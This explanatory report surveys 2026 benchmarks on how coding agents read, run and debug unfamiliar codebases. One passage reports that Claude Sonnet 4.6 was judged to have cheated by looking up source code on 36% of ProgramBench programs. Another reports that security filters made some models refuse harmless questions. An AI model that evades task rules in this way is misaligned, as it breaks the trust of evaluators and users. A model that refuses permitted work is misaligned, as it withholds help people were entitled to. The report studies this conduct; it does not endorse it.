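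Subtracting the no-repository score doesn't remove the effect of memory. An agent reading Django's code can still use what it remembers about Django, and seeing the code may help it remember more. The 0.857 is therefore probably too high for private code, even if that code is equally well written.

Another way to measure memory is to compare a model's answers to questions posted before and after its training data ends. *Beyond Code Snippets* (Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both from 2024, on 482 questions about open-source Java projects from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Models graded the answers from 1 to 10. With no access to the code, Claude averaged 6.59 on questions posted before its cutoff date and 5.44 on later ones, while GPT-4o's average fell from 6.97 to 5.97. Some answers to older questions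 matched the accepted Stack Overflow answers nearly word for word.

Newer questions may be harder, so the models' inability to answer them from memory may not explain the whole drop. But when the models were given tools to retrieve relevant code and told to ignore what they already knew, they did worse than when they answered from memory without code. On questions from after the cutoff, retrieved code raised the average only from 5.44 to 5.68. Those tools fetched a handful of files or a map of dependencies, and current agents explore much more freely, so the small gain is better evidence about 2024 methods than about what agents can now learn by reading code.

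### Less familiar projects

*SWE-QA* (2025), an earlier benchmark built on popular Python projects, had the same problem. Kimi K2 scored 51.47 out of 100 without the repository and 67.72 as an agent. Lyu, Cai and colleagues tried to remove the questions that a model can answer from memory in a successor, *SWE-QA-Pro* (March 2026).

Lyu and colleagues grouped about 1.7 million GitHub issues (reports and requests that users file about a software project) into 48 topics. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then explored 26 projects and wrote new questions and answers in the style of the issues. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to answer the questions without tools, and the researchers discarded the ones they answered well. People then explored the code, corrected the reference answers and settled disagreements, which left 260 questions.

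A model graded the answers from 1 to 10 on correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and reasoning, for a maximum of 50.

| Model | Without tools | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.69 | 40.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.48 | 39.46 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27.55 | 38.69 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.74 | 38.47 |
| GPT-4o | 26.58 | 33.08 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.32 | 23.73 |

The scores without tools look respectable because answers earn points for clarity and relevance even when they are wrong. Those two criteria accounted for 60% of Claude's 27.69 points. Its correctness score rose from 3.34 to 7.34 when it could read the code. Llama's scores did not improve with tools, which Lyu and colleagues attribute to how poorly it used them.

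The filter explains part of the gap between the two columns. It selected questions that three models fail without tools, so those three were bound to score badly without them. It can't explain the whole gap, because GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 weren't used in the filtering and still gained about 10 and 11 points. The projects are also less obscure than the description suggests. They include seaborn, Sphinx and xarray, which are in Code-QA-Bench too, and the popular video downloader yt-dlp.

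Agents did best on questions about where something is, averaging 39.97 across the five commercial models (all of those above except Llama). They averaged 36.78 on questions about why. One "why" question whose reference answer was corrected asked why Hy, a language that translates into Python, produces redundant variables when a program has a chain of conditions. Claude Code answered that Hy's designers had put correct meaning ahead of speed. A human annotator traced the code and found that Hy has an optimisation for this case, but the standard way of writing a chain of conditions uses a form that skips it.

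The model had explained the behaviour with a plausible design philosophy, but the code contained a specific cause. In an undocumented system, nobody would have been there to correct the model. Even the corrected answer explains only the code's behaviour and doesn't settle whether someone meant the standard form to skip the optimisation or forgot about it.

### Questions that developers really asked

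Yang, Wu and colleagues (August 2026) built the *RepoProbe* benchmark from questions on GitHub Discussions, the forums attached to some projects. They chose questions with an accepted answer, from popular projects created since the start of 2024 to reduce the chance that models had seen them in training. They narrowed 5,233 discussions to 500 questions about 50 projects in 15 programming languages. The projects average about 1,200 files and 380,000 lines. In the final round, human reviewers discarded more than half of the remaining questions, mostly because a model could answer them without looking at the project.

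Each question has a 10-point checklist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the accepted answer into one to four facts worth 9 points in total, and the last point is for clarity. The same model then graded each answer fact by fact, and had to write its reasoning before choosing from a few permitted scores. For the late-fee question, a checklist might give 4 points for saying that the count starts at the statement date, 3 for "more than 30 days", 2 for finding the separate corporate fee and 1 for clarity. The answer that scored 0.73 earlier would get 4 out of 10.

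Yang and colleagues tested 20 models, all in Claude Code. GPT-5.2 scored highest at 62.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 62.1%. The newer GPT-5.4 scored 60.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the most complete answers, with full marks on 27.5% of the questions. GPT-5.2 got 84.7% of the points for clarity but only 60.3% of those for facts, so its explanations were often clearer than they were accurate. Clear explanations are easy to believe, and a reader without documentation can check them only against the code.

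Across all 20 models, answers earned full marks least often on questions about business logic (15.8%), compared with just over 19% on questions about architecture or implementation details.

### Edit bias

Yang and colleagues also noticed *edit bias*, in which the model proposes a change to the code when the user needed an explanation. They had Gemini 3 Flash sort the answers that scored below 60% by type of failure, and they checked the edit-bias cases by hand. Edit bias accounted for 10.4% of GPT-5.2's failures and 24.0% of Gemini 3 Pro's, and averaged 15.8% over three models. More often, the model found the right code but misread it (32.7%), gave an explanation that was too vague or incomplete (28.2%), or failed to find the relevant files (18.9%).

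The main example comes from a toolkit for building agents. A Windows user asked whether the project could add a setting for where it saves its logs. The program was failing with an error when it tried to create a symbolic link (a file that points to another file), which Windows does not let ordinary users do. GPT-5.2 wrote a plan for the new setting, which would have left the error in place. The maintainer's solution was to copy the file instead of linking to it.

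This is a good example of missing the real problem, but a less clear example of edit bias, because the user asked for a change and the maintainer's solution was also a change. GPT-5.2 missed the reason behind the request, and the error message was the clue to it. Using Claude Code for every model may also have encouraged proposals to edit, since it is a tool for editing software.

The habit of offering a fix instead of an explanation is still worth watching for in undocumented software. If the billing manager asks why nobody pays a fee on day 30, an agent might offer to replace "more than 30" with "30 or more". The agent would be assuming that the current rule is a mistake, when the manager needs to find out whether it is.

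### Why the benchmarks disagree

The best results on the three benchmarks range from about 60% to about 90%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.891 on Code-QA-Bench's stripped code and 62.1% on RepoProbe, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.772 and 54.1%. Both did worse on RepoProbe even though it doesn't remove documentation, so differences between models can't be the main reason for the range.

| Benchmark by | Origin of the questions | Model | Without the repository | With the repository |
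|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A model, from answers it had already found in the code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% | 89% (code only) |
| Lyu and colleagues | A model, in the style of GitHub issues, with human corrections | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% | 81% |
| Yang and colleagues | Developers asking maintainers for help | Claude Opus 4.6 | Not measured | 62% |

Scoring explains a good part of the difference. Yang and colleagues graded answers from three models with their own checklists and with five-part ratings like SWE-QA's. GPT-5.2 got 91.3% with the ratings and 76.3% with the checklists, and the other two models scored about 14 and 17 points lower with the checklists. The ratings were also less stable. One answer got 50% in one grading run and 90% in another because the grader treated the same claim as an error the first time and as a helpful addition the second. If a similar shift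 applies to Code-QA-Bench, which also uses overall ratings, it would account for roughly half of the gap for Claude Opus 4.6.

Much of the rest probably comes from the questions. In Code-QA-Bench, an agent with the same search and reading tools found each of the 528 answers before the question was written, so another agent could probably find them too. Many of the questions also contain a helpful search term. For example, an agent asked where the function `ipartfrac` is called can search for that name.

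People who post in a project's forum are often stuck, and they describe a goal or a symptom in words that may not appear anywhere in the code. The answer can also depend on something like Windows permissions. Someone who has inherited an undocumented system would ask questions more like these, so RepoProbe's 62% is the more realistic figure for them.

Even that figure depends on partial credit. *RepoEviAgent* (Hu and Xing, 2026) describes a benchmark from November with 334 questions, some of which require running the program. An answer counts only if it contains every essential point. A user who acts on an explanation often needs that standard, because an explanation of the late fee that gets everything right except the starting date still leads to wrong bills.

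In RepoProbe, Yang and colleagues also filtered the questions, keeping one only if the code and the question's own text contained the evidence for every item on its checklist. A question about why the fee is 1.5% would fail that test. It would not be among the 528 questions of Code-QA-Bench either. It could appear only among the 100 that need documentation, and only if someone had written the reason down.

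## What does running the software add to reading it?

The agents in Code-QA-Bench couldn't run any code. This matters little for a function as simple as `late_fee`, but some facts about a program depend on things outside its source code, and others follow from the code only through a calculation too long to do reliably by reading.

### What the source leaves open

The billing system could leave a reader unsure about any of the following.

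| Unknown | In the billing system | How an agent can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | A settings table replaces the 30 days with 45 in some regions | Start the program and print the value it loaded |
| Versions | Python 2 rounds a fee of 2.5 to 3, and Python 3 rounds it to 2 | Check the installed version and call the rounding function |
| Paths that depend on the data | The corporate fee applies only to customers with a certain flag, and perhaps nobody has it | Run the job on a copy of the data and count how often that code runs |
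| Timing | The monthly job runs past midnight, so `days_late` goes up by one partway through | Compare the times in the log |
| Concurrency (several things happening at once) | A customer pays while the job is calculating the fee | Run both together many times and compare the results |

Often an agent only needs to write a few lines of code that call a function with a chosen input and print the result. An existing test is a good starting point because it already contains working set-up code. For questions about order and timing, an agent can read the log that a program writes as it runs, and add temporary code to log more. A debugger pauses the program at a chosen line and displays the values at that moment. If an agent paused the billing system where the monthly job calls `late_fee`, it could see that `days_late` is 31 for a customer whose payment was due 17 days ago, which would show that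 the name is misleading.

The agent needs a safe place to run the software, since a monthly billing job run on the live system would charge real customers. A copy is safer, but it may differ from the live system in the settings the agent wants to know about. Logs from the live system avoid this problem, but they contain only what the programmers chose to record.

Some bugs are hard to understand without running the software. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* takes its bug tasks from past fixes that required logs, reproduction steps or profiling data (measurements of where a program spends its time). Snorkel AI (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude Opus 5 passed the benchmark's behavioural tests in 62.1% of single attempts, 40% better than Claude Opus 4.8. Snorkel AI credits most of the improvement to the investigation tasks.

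### From a guess to an observation

SimpleLogin is an open-source service that gives people extra email addresses and forwards the messages to their real ones. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues) describes how three models handled the question of why replies sometimes reach the wrong SimpleLogin user.

Reading the code is enough to make a good guess about where SimpleLogin sends a reply. When a reply arrives, a lookup finds contacts whose `reply_email` matches the address and returns the first match. The database allows two contacts to have the same `reply_email`, so a reply could go to the wrong person, but the code doesn't specify which match comes first.

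GPT-5.4, working in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, tested the guess. It started a database with the application's code, created two contacts with the same reply address, and sent four replies. It recorded which contact, user and mailbox the program chose for each. After the agent deleted one of the contacts, a reply to the same address went to a different user.

GPT-5.4's answer still failed. The reference answer also covered a reply that matches no contact, and GPT-5.4 never tried one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the cause but sent only one reply, which can't show the same address leading to two people, and its answer scored 0.67 out of 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro only read the code and scored 0.33.

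GPT-5.4's experiment shows that duplicate addresses cause misrouting, but not that the live service has any duplicates. Someone would have to check the real database for those. Nobody needed a specification to call the behaviour wrong, because the person asking had already complained about it.

### The SWE Atlas questions

The Codebase QnA part of SWE Atlas has 124 questions about 11 open-source projects written in Go, Python, C and TypeScript. The agent can build and run the software. Professional engineers studied each project, then wrote deliberately vague questions in everyday language. About 35% concern a system's architecture, 30% the cause of puzzling behaviour, 23% things a newcomer would ask, 9% security and 3% the use of a library.

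One question concerns Grafana, which displays measurements from computer systems and sends alerts when something looks wrong. The person asking has read the code but still can't tell how alerts behave under stress. They want to know what Grafana works on next if many alert rules change while it is already behind on its checks and a data source starts to time out. They also ask whether removing a rule halfway through a check leaves anything behind, and whether results ever appear out of order. They want to see all this happen live, with an explanation of why the output supports the answer.

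Someone reading the code could probably find the time limit and the code that cancels a check. Which takes effect first depends on how slow the data source is and how many rules have changed. To find out, an agent could build Grafana, connect it to a deliberately slow data source, and change the rules while watching the log. To determine whether results can come out of order, it should then go back to the code. A thousand results in the right order don't prove that the wrong order is impossible, and code that always finishes one check before starting the next would be stronger evidence.

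For each question, the engineers also listed the facts that a correct answer must contain, ten to twelve on average. Claude Opus 4.5 marks each fact as present or missing. An answer passes only if it contains every fact, and an agent that changes the project's source code fails automatically.

The table shows some scores from the leaderboard of Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* in late 2026. Each has a margin of error of about 5 points.

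| Model | Harness | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 63.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 60.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 59.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 57.3% |
| GLM 5.2 | mini-SWE-agent | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | mini-SWE-agent | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 40.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 33.3% |

The top three are too close to rank. Progress has been fast in 2026, and Claude Opus 5 gives almost twice as many complete answers as Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the start of the year. A score of 63% is harder to reach here than on RepoProbe, which gives partial credit. If an agent had the same independent chance of including each of 12 facts, it would need a 96% chance per fact to give a complete answer 63% of the time. Missing facts probably cluster in the harder questions, so the real figure per fact may be lower.

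On 28 July 2026 Scale Labs raised the step limit from 250 to 500 for newer models in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. This makes the mini-SWE-agent scores harder to compare. GPT-5.4 scored 36.3% under the old limit, and part of GLM 5.2's lead over it may come from the extra steps. The change doesn't explain the leading models' scores, because those models ran in their makers' own harnesses.

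Security filters stopped Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from answering some harmless questions, and Scale Labs counted these refusals as failures, which lowered the models' scores. Scale Labs puts the same note on Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in its table.

Raghavendra and colleagues compared seven models in mini-SWE-agent. The best generally ran code more often, but they also wrote longer answers. Because the questions ask for observations from a live run, an agent that only reads the code can lose marks even when its explanation is right. The comparison therefore can't show how much running the code helps someone who only wants a correct explanation. The failures are more informative. In 46% of the cases where Claude models missed a required fact, they had explained the code when the task needed an observation. GPT models more often ran experiments but left part of the question unanswered,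 as GPT-5.4 did with SimpleLogin.

### Predicting a result without running the code

Reading can also fail when the code fully determines the answer. Li, Su and Lyu (2026), in *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications*, measured this with RepoReason, a January 2026 benchmark built on the tests of seven Python projects. A test usually ends with an assertion, a line that states what a value must be, for example that a cache now holds 5 items. Li and colleagues hid the value and asked an agent to work it out. The agent could search and read the whole project but not run it.

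To stop models from recalling the answers, the researchers had another model change the names and input data in each test. They then ran the altered test to get the new correct value. They left out tests that depend on randomness, the time or outside systems, so a reader who made no mistakes could have answered all 2,492 tasks.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 67.0% correct, and the other models, all from 2025, scored between 50.6% and 61.0%. On the tasks that GPT-5.2 had labelled hard, Claude scored 47.4% and GPT-5.2 itself only 30.9%. Memory mattered again, since DeepSeek V3.1 scored 73.2% on the original tests and 61.0% on the altered ones.

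Li and colleagues traced which code had influenced each answer, then measured how many lines the agent had to read, how many steps it had to simulate, and how many separate inputs it had to combine. Accuracy dropped sharply beyond about 600 lines and 100 steps. The number of separate inputs mattered most and was the only measure that still predicted errors after the researchers controlled for the other two. When an answer depended on more than 20 inputs, every model except Claude scored below 40%.

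Two failures illustrate this. Jinja2, a tool for filling in text templates, has a function that sorts items and then groups them. The agent correctly worked out what happens to items with a missing value but left out the sorting, so it predicted two groups where the program produces one. In a test of NetworkX, a library for analysing networks, the agent had to list the paths of at most two links. It got the network right but ignored the limit and listed paths with three and four links.

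The number of inputs is still a weak predictor of accuracy. The correlation between the two was between −0.16 and −0.23 depending on the model, so the number of inputs on its own accounts for about 2% to 5% of the variation in which answers were right. The finding is mainly useful for showing what kind of mistake to expect. A bill in an old system might depend on the balance, the statement date, the region, the contract type, earlier credits and a rounding rule. An agent that only reads the code could get most of this right but miss an exemption for corporate customers. Running the code on the customer's record would show the actual amount, so a user who asks for a figure should also ask the agent to run the code.

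### Running a program without its source

A company that has lost a program's source code may still have the executable, the compiled file that the computer runs. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can rebuild a program from the executable and its user documentation. It uses 200 open-source programs that users operate by typing commands, ranging from small utilities to the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg. The agent can run the executable but not open it. It has up to 1,000 steps and six hours to write a program that behaves the same way, in any programming language.

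Hidden tests measure how closely the copy matches the original. To make them, Yang and colleagues had an agent with access to the source run the original on many inputs and record the results. There are about 249,000 tests, with a median of 770 per program, and on average they run 79.7% of a program's lines. The agents rebuilding the programs had no internet access, which they could have used to cheat. In a separate trial that allowed internet access but forbade cheating, a panel of models judged that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had cheated on 36% of the programs, mostly by looking up the source code.

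When the benchmark came out in May 2026, none of the nine models tested passed every test for any program. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. Among the four models that Yang and colleagues looked at most closely, running or inspecting the original program made up between 22.6% (Claude Opus 4.7) and 34.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of actions. On 12 May, Lieret (2026), one of the benchmark's creators, announced the first complete rebuild, by GPT-5.5. It did so twice at different effort settings, once in C and once in Python.

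These programs are public, so a model may have memorized something about them. DAPLab's *sre bench* avoids this by using 19 private programs that experts wrote for the benchmark and then protected against analysis. The best agent scored 61.4% per program file and fully solved 31.5% of the programs. The two benchmarks have different tasks, so their scores aren't comparable.

### Writing down the behaviour first

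Agents on ProgramBench usually stopped early because they had decided that they understood the program well enough. In *SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026), no ordinary run reached the limit of 1,000 steps, and the median run used between 22 and 177 steps, depending on the model.

The agents also lost what they had learned, much as Sapunov's agents dropped correct dependencies from their maps. While copying gomplate, a program that fills in text templates and has a large library of built-in functions, GPT-5.5 saw the full list of function groups at its fourth step. It did not mention six of those groups again in the next 25 steps and left them out of its copy, which then failed 126 tests.

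SpecFirst, from July 2026, splits the work between two agents that use the same model. The first only explores. It tries inputs at the limits of what the program accepts, triggers errors on purpose, combines options, and compares the output for similar inputs. It then writes its findings in a file called `SPEC.md`, under six headings such as "Output format" and "Edge cases". The second agent gets this file along with the documentation and the executable, and writes the program. The table shows the average share of hidden tests passed over all 200 programs.

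| Model | One agent does everything | Exploring and writing notes first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (high effort) | 59.0% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.1% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.7% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 27.5% | 31.4% |

GPT-5.5 passed at least 90% of the tests on 16.5% of programs, up from 5.5%. On the 29 hardest programs, its average rose from 30.8% to 40.0%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a bigger budget alone would not have helped, because the agents never used up their budget. That seems right for agents that can stop whenever they like. But SpecFirst also adds an exploration phase, so it is unclear from the comparison how much of the benefit came from writing notes and how much from exploring longer. With GPT-5.5, the share of the original program's lines that ran during the agents' exploration rose from 55.1% to 60.3%, so about 40% still never ran.

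### Inputs nobody tried

Running a program shows its behaviour only on the inputs tried. Yang and colleagues note that a copy that fails one of their tests is definitely wrong, but one that passes them all may still differ from the original on other inputs.

Some behaviour is almost impossible to find by experiment. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a critique from May 2026, gives the extreme example of a program that behaves differently only when it receives one secret piece of text. Yang and colleagues had checked all 200 programs and reported no hidden test that used a command missing from the documentation. The critique cites two counterexamples in seqtk, a tool for biological sequences, where the tests use commands that the documentation leaves out. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, an August 2026 variant with 50 tasks, adds checks on the tests and environments to make the scores fairer.

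Running the software can miss rare cases even without secrets. If one bill in 10,000 triggers a special rule, an agent that tries 1,000 random bills has about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of never seeing the rule. An agent with the source could find it by reading a single `if`, provided it opens the right file, and could then choose a bill that triggers it. Even running every line can miss behaviour. A call with a balance of 200 on day 31 runs the line that calculates the late fee, but it doesn't show that the same line gives a negative fee for a customer in credit.

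Teams that replace an old system often run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results, but this also misses any differences that those inputs don't trigger. Property-based tests automatically try many more inputs, but someone has to supply the rule they check.

More runs also don't help determine whether a result is right. Another SWE Atlas question concerns k6, a tool that tests how websites cope with heavy traffic. On one Windows machine, all the timings for a request are sometimes zero, and the user suspects a bug. An agent could reproduce the zeros any number of times. According to the reference answer, nothing needs fixing, because the Windows clock is too coarse to tell the two moments apart. That verdict depends on knowing how Windows measures time as well as on k6's output.

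Yang and colleagues compare running the original program to asking a product manager what the output should be. The comparison works in their benchmark because a copy is correct exactly when it matches the original. But a real product manager can also say that the current output is a mistake. An agent that explored the billing program in the SpecFirst way would write "no fee on day 30" in `SPEC.md` whichever contract the company had, so it could record a bug as a rule.

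## Given a reported symptom, can an agent find the faulty code?

Suppose a customer of the billing company writes, "I paid 17 days after the due date and you charged me a late fee. Your terms allow 30 days." This is an *issue text*, a user's or developer's written report of a problem. It gives the agent something missing from the code, a person's judgement that a particular output is wrong. If the customer is right about the terms, the agent only has to find the code responsible, a task called *fault localisation*. In SWE-sweep, which normally withholds the issue text, agents succeed much more often when they receive it.

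The agent can trace the charge back to `late_fee`, then to the monthly job that counts from the statement date. It can check each step by reading or running the code, because each step concerns what the software actually does.

### From a warning to a line

A real example comes from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. Its function `fowlkes_mallows_score` measures how similar two ways of grouping the same items are. In issue 10844, a user reported that the function gives a warning when its numbers get too big, and pointed to this line:

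```python
return tk / np.sqrt(pk * qk) if tk != 0. else 0.
```

Here `pk` and `qk` are 32-bit integers, which have a fixed upper limit. When their product exceeds that limit, the computer keeps only the part that fits, so the score is wrong.

An agent can search for the function's name, which is in the issue's title, and find it at lines 787 to 859 of `supervised.py`. The user had already identified the faulty line, so the agent mainly has to confirm the cause by tracing `pk` and `qk` to where the function calculates them and checking their type. Converting them to a larger type before multiplying fixes the bug.

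*SWE-Explore* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared how 12 search methods handled this issue. Five general coding agents, all using GPT-5.4, found both the function and its tests. Three methods that match the words of the report against the project's files in a single pass did much worse. Two of them returned only contribution guides, help pages and similar files, where words like "overflow" are more common than in the code. The third found the function but ranked it below four such files.

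### The right files but few of the right lines

SWE-Explore contains 848 issues from 203 projects in ten languages, with Python making up 64.5%. The agent reads the issue text, explores the project and returns up to five passages of code, most relevant first, but doesn't fix the issue.

Zhang and colleagues determined the right passages using only issues that at least two earlier runs by strong models had solved. The lines that all the successful runs had read became the core of the reference answer. A language model proposed some additions, and the researchers checked the result by hand. The reference averages 1,578 lines in 4.3 files, while the maintainers' fixes change only 1.4 files on average.

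The five agents found 64% to 68% of the reference files but only 14% to 19% of the reference lines. Changing the model didn't remove the gap. In the same simple harness, Gemini 3 Pro found 37% of the files and 5% of the lines.

The scoring exaggerates this gap. Five passages would have to average more than 300 lines each to cover a typical reference, and agents often return a single function. The reference can also include irrelevant code. For the scikit-learn issue, it has 26 lines, including lines 850 to 870 of `supervised.py`. All five agents and three specialised tools stopped at line 859, so the function almost certainly ends there, which would make 11 of the 26 lines irrelevant to the bug. Codex returned the tightest passage around the faulty line but found only 50% of the reference lines, compared with 58% for Claude Code, which returned the whole function.

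Testing whether a model can fix the bug without the missing lines is a better way to judge how much they matter. The researchers had GPT-5.4 try to fix 150 of the bugs while seeing only the passages that a search method had returned. It fixed 59.7% with the full reference, 41.3% to 50.3% with the five agents' passages, and 4.7% with random ones. It fixed 59.3% with the output of CoSIL, a tool that follows the links between pieces of code and found 79% of the reference lines. The missing lines therefore lowered the fix rate with the agents' passages by roughly 9 to 18 percentage points, much less than the agents' coverage of 14% to 19% might suggest.

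The researchers also hid parts of the reference. On the easier bugs, success stayed low until between half and three-quarters of the reference passages were visible, then rose sharply. Once the model had that much, adding irrelevant code did little harm. So when an agent is looking for a bug in an old system, reading too much seems safer than reading too little.

### Code that people marked as relevant

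*ContextBench* (February 2026) uses developers' judgments of which code matters for 1,136 issues, chosen to be difficult, from 66 repositories in eight languages. Experienced developers started from the maintainers' fix and marked the code someone would need to understand to write it. To check that they had marked enough, the researchers gave GPT-5 only the marked code and asked for several fixes, at least one of which had to pass the tests. When none passed, other developers marked the code again and the group settled on a final version. Another person removed anything unnecessary. The final marked code averages about 460 lines per issue, less than a third of SWE-Explore's reference.

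The table shows how four models from 2025 did on a subset of 500 issues, using mini-SWE-agent. Recall is the share of the code marked by people that the agent gathered, and precision is the share of the gathered code that people had marked.

| Model | File recall | File precision | Line recall | Line precision | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.720 | 0.665 | 0.588 | 0.374 | 53.0% |
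| GPT-5 | 0.682 | 0.709 | 0.606 | 0.301 | 47.2% |
| Devstral 2 | 0.660 | 0.693 | 0.404 | 0.485 | 40.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.587 | 0.752 | 0.313 | 0.529 | 36.4% |

File recall on ContextBench is close to SWE-Explore's, but line recall is two to four times that of SWE-Explore's five agents. The higher line recall probably has more to do with the tests than with the models, since ContextBench counts everything the agent gathered, has no limit of five passages, and uses a smaller reference.

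In *ContextBench*, Gemini and Devstral had higher precision than recall at the level of lines, so the paper's conclusion that all the models favour recall holds at that level only for GPT-5 and Claude. Gemini and Devstral also fixed the fewest bugs, which fits *SWE-Explore*'s finding that missing code does more damage than extra code.

More elaborate harnesses didn't help much. With GPT-5, four agents with specialised search tools had line recalls of 0.461 to 0.584, while the minimal mini-SWE-agent had 0.606. The four agents fixed 45.2% to 51.2% of the bugs, and mini-SWE-agent fixed 47.2%.

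Agents also failed to use some of the relevant code they had found. Before submitting a fix, each agent had to list the code it considered essential. *ContextBench* measures the drop between what an agent had found and what it used at the end. The drop was 0.18 for GPT-5, 0.20 for Claude, and about 0.43 for Gemini and Devstral. The agents may have forgotten the code or wrongly decided that it didn't matter.

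### Wrong fixes in the right place

*Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 16,758 runs by seven models in three harnesses, comparing each run with the maintainers' fix to see how far the agent got before it went wrong. An agent counted as reaching a stage if it found, read or edited at least half of the right files or functions. The table shows GPT-5's failed runs in the SWE-agent harness on two sets of bugs: SWE-bench Verified and PolyBench Verified, which has projects in Java, JavaScript and TypeScript as well as Python.

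| Where the run went wrong | SWE-bench Verified | PolyBench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Opened too few of the right files | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| Opened the files but read too few of the right functions | 4.3% | 41.3% |
| Read the functions but edited the wrong ones | 20.9% | 8.7% |
| Edited the right functions, but the fix was wrong | 68.1% | 31.2% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that finding the code isn't the main obstacle for capable models. Their conclusion holds on SWE-bench Verified, where the other four capable models had similar results. But on PolyBench, 60% of GPT-5's failures happened because it didn't find or read enough of the right code. A private billing system may be more like PolyBench, since models probably remember the famous Python projects in SWE-bench Verified.

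The researchers then sorted 914 failed runs on SWE-bench Verified in which the agent had edited the right functions. In 39.7% of them, the agent reached the right code and then abandoned or broke its own progress, which the researchers call *coherence collapse*. Usually the agent had edited the right file at least three times and kept none of those changes. In 97 runs, the agent made an edit that closely resembled the maintainers' fix, then spoiled it with another edit.

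One of these bugs was in Django, where a text field checked the length of its contents even if it had no maximum length. At step 34, Qwen3-32B wrote exactly the same fix as the maintainers, which adds the check only when there is a maximum. Fourteen steps later, it tried to make the same fix again but replaced a larger block of code, deleting an unrelated line that the field needed.

Four other runs also produced the maintainers' fix and then lost it, and all five lost fixes passed the benchmark's tests when the researchers resubmitted them. The researchers suggest that the harness should save any edit that passes the tests. This would work where a good test exists, but the tests that confirmed these five fixes were the benchmark's hidden tests. In an undocumented system, the agent would first have to write a test that correctly reproduces the reported problem. With such a test, the agent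 would also have had a reason to stop at step 34.

An automatic rule assigned the categories, mostly by comparing the text of the edits with the text of the maintainers' fix. A second researcher independently labelled 100 of the runs and agreed with the rule on the broad category in 90% of them. In every disagreement, the researcher chose coherence collapse and the rule chose another category, so the 39.7% figure may be too low.

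### How far a problem reaches

An agent can also make a sensible fix that covers only part of the problem. In May 2026 the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) published an engineer's experiments on Kubernetes, a system of several million lines that runs programs across many computers. The engineer took nine bugs that contributors were fixing at the time and gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the text of each issue. The model searched the code in three ways: through an index that returns relevant snippets, by exploring a local copy of the files, or with both.

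One bug involved an error that occurs when Kubernetes tries to create something that already exists. The contributors' fix passed the error to the calling code in a form it could recognise, and changed that code to tolerate this one case. In all three setups, the agent instead suppressed the error where it arose. This removed the symptom but also changed which part of the program was responsible for handling the error.

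Another bug put containers (packaged programs that Kubernetes runs) in the wrong order after a computer's clock moved backwards. The contributors fixed the bug by sorting containers by an existing count of restarts. The agent instead added a new field to sort by in every setup, and with the index alone it corrected one sorting routine but missed a second. For a networking bug on Windows, it fixed the central fault every time but left out necessary changes in other files.

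The engineer concluded that the main difficulty is discovering the scope of a problem, because the agent stops once the reported symptom seems to be gone. The search method made little difference to this, and the quality of the report mattered more. All three setups did well when an issue named the file, the function and the expected behaviour.

Nine bugs and one model are a small sample, and the engineer scored each answer against a contributor's fix that was still under review. Each run had a five-minute limit, but the average run took between 76 and 145 seconds, so the agent usually stopped before reaching it.

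In the billing system, the corporate fee in `legacy` might also count from the statement date. The customer wouldn't mention that in the complaint. If it does, an agent that fixed only the monthly job would leave corporate customers with the same problem.

### Fixes that pass the tests

Even the fee in the complaint has more than one possible fix. An agent could change the monthly job to count from the due date, or raise the limit in `late_fee` from 30 days to 44. Both changes cancel this customer's fee and give the same results for everyone with 14 days to pay. But if some customers have 30 days to pay, the higher limit would charge them from the 15th day after the due date. A test based on the complaint would pass with either change. Passing would show that the agent had traced this symptom to a cause, but an agent that raised the limit might still believe that every customer has 14 days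 to pay.

*Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a similar case, a change to how Django escapes special characters (rewrites them so that a browser displays them as text). The fix passes because the developers' tests check only the escaped text. Code elsewhere that processes web addresses also needed to change, but no test runs it.

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence on how often accepted fixes differ from the maintainers', including results from PatchDiff. This tool compares how an AI-written fix and the maintainers' fix behave on the same inputs. Of 877 AI-written fixes that had passed the benchmark's tests, 68 (8%) failed when researchers ran more of the developers' own tests, and 260 (30%) behaved differently from the maintainers' fix.

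Two fixes may handle an input differently without either being wrong if nobody has specified what should happen. Wu and colleagues stress that someone has to compare each difference with the requirements. The 30% is therefore the share of fixes that need a closer look, while the 8% is stronger evidence of broken behaviour.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. They had language models create faulty versions of the maintainers' fixes that still passed the existing tests, and then write tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 fixes from 30 leading systems that the original tests had accepted. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

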